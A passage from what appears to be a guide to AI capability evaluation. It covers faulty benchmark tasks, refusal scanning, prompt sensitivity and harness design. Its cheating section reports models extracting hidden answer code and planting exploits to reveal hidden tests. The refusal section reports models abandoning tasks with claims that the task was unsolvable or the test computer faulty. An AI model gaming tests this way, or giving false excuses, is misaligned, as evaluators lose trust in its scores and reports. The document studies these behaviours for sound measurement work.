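Dropping tasks that models fail will raise the score whether or not the tasks are faulty, so the new score is only as reliable as the judgment about which tasks are faulty. That judgment has some support here, because a team at Amazon had already checked the same benchmark and its verdict matched that of Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 tasks. Language models were less reliable on their own. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. Both found nearly all of the 25 faulty tasks, but 12 of the tasks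 GPT-5 flagged and 9 of those Claude flagged were ones the human reviewers considered sound. Testers who relied on either model would have thrown out sound tasks that the agents had failed.

OpenAI has audited two well-known coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in which a model must repair real software and automatic tests check the repair. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it had audited had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Those 138 problems were the 27.6% of the benchmark that models often failed to solve. Since flawed tests cause failures, flawed problems were bound to be more common in this group than in the rest of the benchmark.

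The figure therefore corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share is at least that, and it could be higher because some of the other 362 problems may also be flawed. But models usually solve those 362, so their tests must accept at least some solutions. An audit of frequent failures also reveals little about tests that are too lenient, because lenient tests produce passes. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the solutions that passed, often because of code quality.

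In July 2026, OpenAI reported that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks, were broken. The known share of broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified is lower, at 16% of the full set. The 59.4% figure can't be compared directly with the 30% because it isn't a share of the full SWE-bench Verified set.

Faulty scoring can also affect one model more than others. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a collection of tasks that METR uses, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and that overly strict marking on CORE-Bench had a similar effect for another model.

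### Refusals

Safeguards can lower a capability score in two ways. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they may also add classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Removing one safeguard leaves the other in place, so an evaluator testing dangerous abilities usually needs a helpful-only model, which doesn't refuse, with the classifiers switched off.

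Refusals are easy to mistake for inability if nobody reads the logs. Dubois and colleagues ran each of the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench ten times. In each exercise, the model has to find a hidden piece of text. The scores were unexpectedly low, and in some runs the model had described key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models phrase them differently.

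The researchers then built a scanner that read each log from start to finish and chose one of four labels:

- No refusal: the model earnestly tries to solve the task.
- Partial refusal: it objects at some point but makes meaningful progress.
- Indirect refusal: it avoids the task without openly refusing.
- Critical refusal: it refuses persistently and never attempts the task.

In validation, the scanner chose the same label as a human 99.0% of the time, though one of the researchers supplied the human labels. The guide names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the scanner, so it is unclear which model produced this result.

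The review also found models that abandoned an exercise early, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the test computer was faulty. Dubois and colleagues widened the definition of indirect refusal to cover such cases. This is reasonable, since a model that is unwilling to help may make excuses. But a model that is stuck may write the same thing, and the wider definition would then count a real failure as a refusal. Sometimes the test computer really is faulty. A reader may not be able to tell from the log alone which of these happened.

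The cleanest solution is to rerun the refused tasks with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Until then, testers can only give a range. Suppose that of 400 runs, 120 succeed, 220 fail after a genuine attempt and 60 end in refusal. The score is 30% if refusals count as failures and 45% if they count as successes. Excluding refusals gives 35%, but this assumes that the model would have done equally well on the tasks it refused. Models are more likely to refuse the tasks that look most dangerous, which may well be harder than the rest. METR's guidelines class ethical refusals as spurious, on the grounds that a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them, so an evaluator following the guidelines could report 45%.

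An evaluator who can test only the public version can make a narrower claim about what the model does for users who cannot get around its safeguards. For an attacker who has a jailbreak or can fine-tune stolen weights, the score is only a lower bound, and the more often the model refused, the further its real ability might be above that score. OpenAI asks evaluators to report whether refusals affected their results and in how many samples. Kirgis and colleagues note that AISI's researchers found they had been underestimating models on a cybersecurity evaluation because the models refused, sometimes abruptly and sometimes by gradually disengaging.

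Developers train a helpful-only model differently from the public version, so the two may differ in more than their willingness to answer. To check, testers can run both on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the scores match on those tasks but differ on the dangerous ones, refusals probably explain the difference.

### Cheating

Unlike most of the errors described so far, cheating, which OpenAI and others call reward hacking, usually makes models look more capable than they are. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. Kirgis and colleagues give examples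 from other evaluations, in which models found published solutions to hacking exercises online or looked up a bug fix in the software's later history.

METR checks for cheating every time it measures a model's time horizon. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first chooses a harness and fixes spurious failures on a small tuning set, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the scores. The evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

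According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's successes at first implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of these successes came from reward hacking, and when METR gave no credit for those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Such a large correction gives the reviewers a lot of influence. METR's 2024 guidelines say that testers should not exclude or rerun runs to lower a score, and that a significantly lower score after such changes is evidence of gaming. The rule is meant for spurious failures, but the same reasoning applies to cheating, because a developer that wanted a reassuring result could label unwelcome successes as cheating. OpenAI recommends that a report state which successes the reviewers disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision.

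GPT-5.6 Sol's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how cheating was counted. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness, and it calculated the time horizon at a 50% success rate in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
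| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measurements above 16 hours and does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of what the model can do.

The estimates differ so much because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve to the success rates on tasks of different lengths:

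$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here t is the time a skilled human needs for a task, P(t) is the model's probability of success, and b determines how steeply that probability falls each time t doubles. The time horizon h is the value of t at which P(t) is one half.

A simplified example with only two task lengths shows the effect. A model succeeds on 80% of 4-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, 40% of its runs are honest successes, 30% are honest failures and 30% are cheats. Counting the cheats as failures gives a 40% success rate on the 16-hour tasks and a time horizon, the task length at which the curve through both points crosses 50%, of about 12 hours. Discarding the cheats raises the rate to 57% and the horizon to about 23 hours. Counting them as successes raises the rate to 70%, which makes the curve much flatter and puts the horizon at about 141 hours, 12 times the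 first estimate and far beyond the length of any task in the test.

None of the three treatments is right in general. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with skills it may not have. A task that would take a skilled programmer two days may contain a bug that gives away the answer in minutes. A model that uses the bug has shown that it can find and exploit a flaw, but not that it can do two days of programming. Kirgis and colleagues accept that finding and exploiting flaws may itself be an important capability. An evaluator testing for hacking skill might consider it more relevant than programming ability.

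Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability. When a model copies the answer, the test doesn't show whether it could have solved the problem honestly. A model may cheat on tasks it can solve because cheating is quicker, and METR's standard method then gives too low a figure. That method is a sensible precaution against undeserved credit, but it is risky when the test is meant to establish what the model cannot do.

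Discarding the runs in which a model cheated assumes that, without cheating, it would have done as well on them as on the remaining runs. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs overstate its ability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the cheating runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR therefore relied on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged from these that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. This judgment is plausible, but it rests partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

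If time allows, it is better to close the loophole and run the task again, as METR's guidelines recommend for bugs in general. If the model then succeeds without cheating, it has the ability, and if it fails, that is stronger evidence of inability than a disqualified run. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Neither measure helps with cheating that reviewers miss, and any such runs still count as successes in all three of METR's figures.

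## Finding a good prompt and measuring sensitivity to wording

Once testers have repaired the broken tasks and read the failed runs, the prompt is usually the easiest thing left to improve. A language model computes the probability of each possible next token from all the text before it, so changing the prompt changes those probabilities, and sometimes the answer, even though the weights stay the same.

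*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how reliably models answer, uses five versions of a prompt for multiple-choice reasoning questions. The baseline asks for only the letter of the correct option. Of the other four, one puts the instruction before the question, one adds three solved examples, one asks the model to think step by step before giving the letter, and one drops the instruction and ends with "The answer is:".

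These changes affect the score in different ways. Moving an instruction changes only the presentation, while solved examples show the model what kind of answer the testers want. Asking for steps lets the model use intermediate results, because each step it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The answer format can change the score even if the model's reasoning is the same, for instance when the scoring program accepts only a letter and the model writes out the option in full.

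### Spread and best score

Suppose testers try several prompts, p₁ to pₙ, that a sensible user might write, and measure the score S with each. They can then calculate two numbers:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i S(p_i) - \min_i S(p_i), \qquad \text{best} = \max_i S(p_i)$$

The spread of scores across prompts measures how sensitive a model's performance is to wording, while the best score is a lower-bound estimate of its capability. If model A scores 48%, 50% and 52% with three prompts and model B scores 30%, 45% and 60%, then A is the safer choice for a company whose customers will phrase requests in their own way. B is the greater concern if an attacker can try all three prompts. Adding a confusing fourth prompt on which B scores 10% would widen its spread from 30 to 50 points without changing what B can do.

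Luck affects both numbers. If ten equally good prompts each have a 50% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, and the attempts are independent, the highest and lowest scores will differ by about 15 points on average. Testers should therefore measure how much the score varies when they rerun the same prompt. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) did this in a test of undergraduate thermodynamics. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% across 17 prompts, while run-to-run scatter was only about 3 points, so the wording clearly mattered. Luck also inflates the best score, so testers confirm it on the held-out set.

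### Formatting and rigid scoring

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) prompted much of the concern about formatting with *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed only details that shouldn't affect the meaning, such as capital letters, spacing, the punctuation after a label, and whether the options were marked with letters or Roman numerals. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families and GPT-3.5.

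The median spread across prompt formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. The problem persisted with larger models, more solved examples and training to follow instructions. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, and changing the format could reverse which of two models scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, there was about a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points in a second format.

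Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and scored the results in two ways. The first was conventional. For multiple-choice questions, they took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, and for most of the open-ended questions, they used a program that extracted the answer or compared its words with the reference. For the second, they gave another language model the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response, and asked whether the response matched.

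On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points across prompt templates. When a language model judged the answers instead, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. A tester who used conventional scoring with the worst template would have reported a score 65 points too low.

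Scoring answers doesn't always require a language model. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. The multiple-choice comparison changed how the model answered as well as how it was scored. Under the conventional method, the model never wrote an answer, while the judge read a written response, so some of the improvement may have come from letting the model respond normally.

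For their main results, Sclar and colleagues ranked the answer options by probability. Their alternative method required the response to begin with the exact expected answer. Hua and colleagues criticise both kinds of method, but they did not rerun the 2023 tasks or models, so they have not shown how much of the 76-point spread was due to scoring. Even so, that figure is a poor guide to how a current model behaves when it can write its answer and a competent scorer reads it.

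Part of the earlier claim still holds. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model answering each question under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the model was right under every template or wrong under every template. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, this was true of only 52%. Average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel out. Rankings of the four open models on GPQA also remained unstable. With the judge, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.15 to 0.50, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

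An upper estimate of a model's capability depends on whether different prompts lead it to solve different tasks. If a model always solves 30 of 100 tasks, never solves another 30, and solves each of the other 40 with half the prompts, every prompt may score about 50%. But an attacker who can recognise success could get 70 of the tasks done by trying several prompts. This calculation works better for tasks that are hard to pass by chance, because on multiple-choice questions some of the answers that change between prompts will be lucky guesses.

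Judges are also sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges with two equivalent sets of instructions for choosing the better of two responses. On eight of ten questions, GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the same response under both sets, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. Comparing a response with a known correct answer is easier than choosing the better of two, and Hua and colleagues got almost the same results with a second judge. Testers should still check a sample of verdicts by hand.

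### Reasoning models

Hua and colleagues tested no dedicated reasoning models, but Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight of them on questions from the US law school admission test. One prompt just asked for the answer. Another told the model that it was an expert instructor and gave it a method for eliminating wrong options. The last told the model to reply with only the letter of its answer.

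On 1,037 questions, no model's accuracy varied by more than 1.5 points across the three prompts. Six of the models scored above 93%, so a better prompt could not have helped them much. The other two scored around 60% and were nearly as stable. On a smaller set of 77 questions, one of these weaker models had ranged from 53% to 70%. Ku calculated that this difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared on the larger set.

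Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, found a larger effect on one benchmark. They compared the fixed prompts of HELM, a standard evaluation system, with four other prompting methods on seven benchmarks. The best alternative raised the average score of o3-mini, the only reasoning model, by 2.3 points, compared with 4.8 to 12.6 points for the other five models. But on GPQA, o3-mini rose from 57.6% to 66.6% when the researchers kept the instruction and changed only the template around it. GPT-4o fell from 45.5% to 41.7% with the same change. Some of the baseline scores came from a public leaderboard rather than new runs, so the template may not explain all of o3-mini's gain.

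A bad prompt can still ruin a reasoning model's score. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) reversed their method for improving prompts to find one that made GPT-5 Mini fail. The prompt mixed facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins into ordinary instructions. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10% on 30 competition mathematics problems, attempted five times each. The researchers read the responses and found that the failure was spurious, because most responses ended with the words "final answer" copied from the instructions instead of the answer itself.

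*Brittlebench* (2026) reports that models remain sensitive to prompts across model sizes and reasoning settings, and that this sensitivity can change model rankings. The evidence so far suggests that strong reasoning models are fairly robust to sensible rewording of short questions, but not to every template. This evidence is less informative about long agent tasks, where the prompt also has to explain the tools and the goal.

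In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each, with a language model scoring the responses. Instructions with higher average scores also had scores that varied less across versions, and the stable ones tended to use precise technical terms and say exactly what to do. For example, "validate function parameters" leaves less room for interpretation than "check the inputs". Xie and colleagues call the link between average score and stability a scaling law, but part of it may be a ceiling effect, since scores near the top of a 100-point scale can't vary much. Some of the rewrites also added ambiguity or irrelevant background, so the versions differed in more than style.

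### Automatic prompt optimization

Testers can also have a program search for better prompts. GEPA, the method Agrawal and colleagues developed, starts with a simple prompt and two separate groups of tuning tasks, one for learning from failures and one for comparing prompts. It then works as follows:

1. Score the starting prompt on the comparison tasks and put it in a pool of candidates.
2. Pick a candidate from the pool. GEPA favors prompts that have the best score on many individual tasks, even if their average is not the highest, so that it does not keep refining one idea.
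3. Run the candidate on a few of the learning tasks. Record the model's work, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages from a compiler.
4. Give this record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and proposes a revised prompt.
5. Run the revised prompt on the same few tasks. If it does better, score it on all the comparison tasks and add it to the pool. Otherwise discard it.
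6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the highest average on the comparison tasks.

Agrawal and colleagues then measured the chosen prompts on separate test tasks. Across six benchmarks, the average score rose from 45.2% to 54.9% for Qwen3 8B and from 53.0% to 65.2% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Much of GPT-4.1 Mini's improvement came from a 31-point gain on HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several documents. Without that benchmark, its average gain would have been about 8 points instead of 12. Both models are small, so the strongest models may benefit less.

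GEPA's search took between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per benchmark with Qwen3 8B, mostly to compare candidate prompts. Searches like this are cheap when the questions are short. Aali and colleagues used two other optimizers, and their most expensive run cost less than $10. Agent tasks could cost far more. GEPA's average of 3,936 attempts could use almost 2 billion tokens at the limit of 500,000 tokens per attempt that METR used in 2024. For such tasks, testers may have to read the failures and revise the prompt by hand, or tune it on shorter tasks that need the same skills.

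### Using a prompt on another model

A prompt tuned for one model may help another. Agrawal and colleagues used the prompts GEPA had found for Qwen3 8B, unchanged, with GPT-4.1 Mini. Scores rose by an average of 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from tuning on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. Most of the 9.0 points came from HotpotQA. On the two mathematics benchmarks, the reused prompts raised scores by 3.3 and 1.1 points, compared with 10.0 and 5.9 from direct tuning.

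One plausible explanation is that information about the task transfers between models better than changes that suit one model's habits. GEPA's prompt for HotpotQA explains that the second search should look for the missing facts instead of repeating the question, which would help almost any model. Sclar and colleagues' formatting choices contained no information about the task, and they transferred poorly.

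An old prompt is a reasonable starting point for a new model, but testers should also try a plain one. Even a prompt optimizer can lower scores. One that Aali and colleagues used reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 64.7% to 56.5%.

### Reasoning effort and sampling settings

Testers must also choose how much a reasoning model reasons before it answers, and many models have a reasoning-effort setting for this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that higher effort generally improves performance but costs more, with the largest gains in fields such as advanced mathematics. It wants evaluators to report the setting. In Ku's experiments, the setting mattered more than the prompt, and turning reasoning off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 lowered accuracy by up to 8 points.

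This may also explain why prompts that ask for step-by-step work help some models more than others. Adding this request raised the average score across all of Aali and colleagues' models and benchmarks from 61.4% to 66.2%. For o3-mini, which reasons without being asked, the score went from 73.2% to 72.7%. To estimate capability, testers should normally use the highest effort setting, after checking on the tuning tasks that it helps and that the model does not run out of tokens.

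Sampling settings control how the model chooses each token from its probabilities. The main one is temperature, T. If a token has probability pᵢ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 80% and 20% to two possible tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the more likely token rises to 94%, and at 2 it falls to 67%. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely token. Two related settings exclude unlikely tokens. The top_k setting keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top_p keeps just enough of them to reach a chosen total probability.

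A low temperature makes results more repeatable, but a higher one may be better when the model has several attempts, because it produces more varied answers. The Network warns that outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests. One run at zero therefore doesn't give an exact score.

### When to stop searching

In its checklist, AISI tells researchers to try every prompt technique that could improve performance, but they can always write another prompt. Aali and colleagues' results seem to justify stopping early. Once the prompt asked for step-by-step work, optimizers that also searched for better examples and instructions raised the average score only from 66.2% to 66.3%.

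However, a search can stop finding better prompts because of its method, even when better prompts exist. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, one of those optimizers, MIPROv2, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 5.6 points, while GEPA raised it by 12.2. A team that stopped when MIPROv2 found no more improvements would have missed more than half of GEPA's gain. Many of these tasks involved several steps, so there may have been more to explain in a prompt than there was for the short questions in Aali and colleagues' study.

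Testers can decide in advance how much effort to put into searching for a prompt, based on the effort they expect from a real user or attacker. They should try at least two quite different approaches within that limit, such as revising the prompt by hand after reading failures and running a prompt optimizer. They can reasonably stop when neither approach raises the score by more than it varies between runs and the remaining failures don't come from misunderstood instructions or lost answers. If the model understands the task but can't open a file or loses track of earlier work, testers should improve the harness instead of the prompt.

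## Giving the model tools, memory and a suitable harness

A model acts on its surroundings only through the harness, so a fault in the harness can look like a fault in the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines a harness h as three procedures. C selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model sees. U carries out the model's actions and updates the stored record. T controls when the run ends. In simplified form, each step of a run is

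$$c_t = C_h(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_m(\,\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = U_h(s_t, a_t)$$

Here s_t is everything the harness has stored by step t, c_t is the text it sends to the model, and a_t is the model's response. The weights of model m determine only π_m, the probabilities of its possible responses to that text, and the harness determines the rest.

### The agent loop and where it breaks

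Suppose testers ask a model to find and fix the fault that makes an online shop charge some customers twice. The model reads the task and the list of tools, reasons that the payment records might show a pattern, and calls a tool to search them. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the record of the task. The model reads that every double charge followed a slow response from the bank, so it looks for the code that repeats a payment. After a few dozen such steps, it has written a fix and runs the shop's tests.

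A missing tool or lost context could have ended this run early. If the only clue is in a screenshot and the harness can't pass images to the model, the model has to guess. Once the record outgrows the context window, the harness has to remove something. If it deletes the oldest messages, it may delete the discovery about slow responses, and the model will then search the payment records again.

A limit of 50 turns might stop the model while its tests are still running. How much work the model can do within that limit depends on the harness. *Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of software engineering agents, notes that a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent makes roughly one tool call per step. A harness that allows several calls per step lets the model do more in the same number of turns.

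Poor error handling does more damage the longer the task is. Suppose a model writes 1% of its tool calls in the wrong format, and the harness ends the run at the first such mistake. The model will complete 100 calls only 37% of the time. If the harness instead returns an error message and lets the model retry each failed call once, with the same 1% chance of a mistake, the model will complete all 100 calls 99% of the time. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compares pairings of models and harnesses, reports that the model Kimi benefits in this way from openJiuwen, a harness that catches errors Kimi tends to make.

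Sometimes a score is low because of the adapter that connects the harness to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% on a benchmark with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one.

Testers can usually recognise these failures in the logs. A model that has lost its context repeats earlier searches, and a run that hit a limit stops in the middle of useful work.

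### ARC-AGI-3 and the cost of forgetting

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks. The model gets no instructions and has to infer the rules and the goal by making moves and watching what happens. Its score depends on how efficiently it finishes the levels compared with people, so it needs to remember what it has learned.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI's study of the model's attempts, attributes much of the trouble to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record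 exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning from turn to turn and used compaction, which summarizes old messages instead of deleting them. The summary loses detail, but it can preserve a rule that the model discovered early on. Compaction also leaves the context window less full, and OpenAI says that a fuller window can slightly impair performance.

On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI published only the combined gain, so nobody can tell from this experiment how much each change contributed. Measuring that would take two more sets of runs, each with only one of the changes.

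The 38.3% is easy to compare with the wrong scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% comes from a different set of games, ARC Prize's semi-private ones, as Agentpedia, a site for software developers, points out. Comparing the two scores would suggest a gain of about fivefold, but the gain on the same games was less than threefold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but those two scores came from different harnesses and different sets of games.

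ARC Prize then ran both kinds of harness itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published when OpenAI launched the model in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, in which the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations.

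| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At the maximum setting, the harnesses' scores differ by 36 points, and the gap is larger at every lower setting. Effort had little effect on scores in the Provider Adapter but a large effect in the Standard harness, perhaps because a model that reasons longer can reconstruct more of what it has lost. That wouldn't explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort. ARC Prize runs each evaluation only once, so luck may have played some part.

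The Provider Adapter was cheaper than the Standard harness at every setting, so more money would not have closed the gap. Its runs cost about $17,000 to $23,000, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter and took less than a third of the time.

Scores depended on the model as well as the harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote unusually precise and dense notes, in a shorthand it had invented for recording objects, rules and unfinished plans. Astra could apparently make up for some of the missing memory, but not all of it.

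### Whether the gain belongs to the model

Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so it is debatable whether the model or the harness should get credit for the extra points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and it uses that harness to compare companies' models on equal terms.

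ARC Prize also worries that a model's score may reflect the intelligence of the people who built its harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The high score evidently depended on strategies that people had worked out for the familiar game.

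OpenAI replies that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in its products. On this view, the official harness took away the model's normal access to its earlier reasoning. TNW acknowledges that the Provider Adapter uses documented features that any developer can call.

The Decoder reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI's July experiment by ruling out harnesses that were made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that are available to all customers and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He concedes that using different settings for different companies may create a parity problem, but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

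By that standard, the gain from retained reasoning and compaction counts as the model's own, because both features only preserve what the model learned on its own and add no information about the games.

The question matters less to someone who wants to know what a model cannot do. Ordinary customers can use these features, so the gain counts towards C(B), the best score within the budget. Even a harness that relies heavily on human expertise counts if the relevant attackers could build it. But the Opus 4.6 result shows that a high score from such a harness may not carry over to other tasks.

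The same reasoning applies to tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and model the patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no such tools. That is fair when comparing Astra with those testers, but real hackers have computers, so evaluators of hacking skill have no reason to withhold one from the model.

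### Compaction in simulated cyberattacks

OpenAI's cyber ranges, like the puzzle games, are difficult for a model that loses earlier information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card describes 15 scenarios in which a model has to plan an attack on a simulated network, exploit several weaknesses and chain them together. The model may need a password from an early step much later, which would help explain the benefit OpenAI reports from using compaction with GPT-5.5.

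The pass rate in the system card can't measure that benefit because it doesn't compare harnesses. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios, or 93%, but it had 16 trials at each and needed only one success to pass. This rule can hide a large difference between harnesses. A model that succeeds in 40% of trials with one harness and 15% with another will pass a scenario almost every time with the first and about 93% of the time with the second. Testers who want to know whether a harness helps should compare success rates per trial, even if they use the one-success rule for the final result.

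### CORE-Bench: a better harness and better grading

CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In the hardest version, the model must install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the output. Researchers at Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents, first ran every model in their own harness, CORE-Agent, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%.

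Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team checked his results and published them in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. With the original grading, switching the harness to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points, to 78%.

The rise from 78% to 95% came from grading. The grading program had rejected some answers over tiny rounding differences and others that were based on valid readings of an ambiguous question. The team checked the answers by hand, marked eight of them correct and removed one task because the data it needed was no longer online.

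The rise from 42% to 95% should not all be credited to Claude Code, because the 42% was scored under the old grading, whose stricter marking may have failed some of CORE-Agent's correct solutions too. Many of the grading errors came to light only when a capable agent solved tasks in ways the team had not expected. A better harness can therefore reveal faults in a benchmark that nobody noticed while scores were low.

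The other Claude models did not all benefit. These scores, from the same post and the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, all use the original grading.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 appeared to be worse than the older Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent but was far better in Claude Code. Each figure comes from one run on 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's 9-point loss in Claude Code is only four tasks and could be chance. Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks is much harder to attribute to chance.

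The team isn't sure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may have held back a stronger one. In either case, a harness that suits this year's model may understate what next year's can do, and a team that keeps the same harness for consistency could mistake the growing gap for a lack of progress.

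### METR's test of product harnesses

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) uses longer tasks to examine whether testers should always use the developer's product, as Claude Code's success on CORE-Bench might suggest. METR had already measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in two of its general-purpose harnesses. It then remeasured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex.

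METR's ReAct harness is little more than the basic agent loop. In its Triframe harness, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals before the harness carries out the highest-rated one. Codex is also a simple loop, but it has a better tool for editing files. Claude Code has a main loop too, but it can start extra copies of the model to search code or make plans. Both products have much longer prompts, and each company has optimized its product for its own models.

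To see how firm the differences were, METR repeatedly resampled its results and recalculated the time horizons.

| Model | METR's harness | Product harness | Resamples in which the product did better |
|---|---|---|---|
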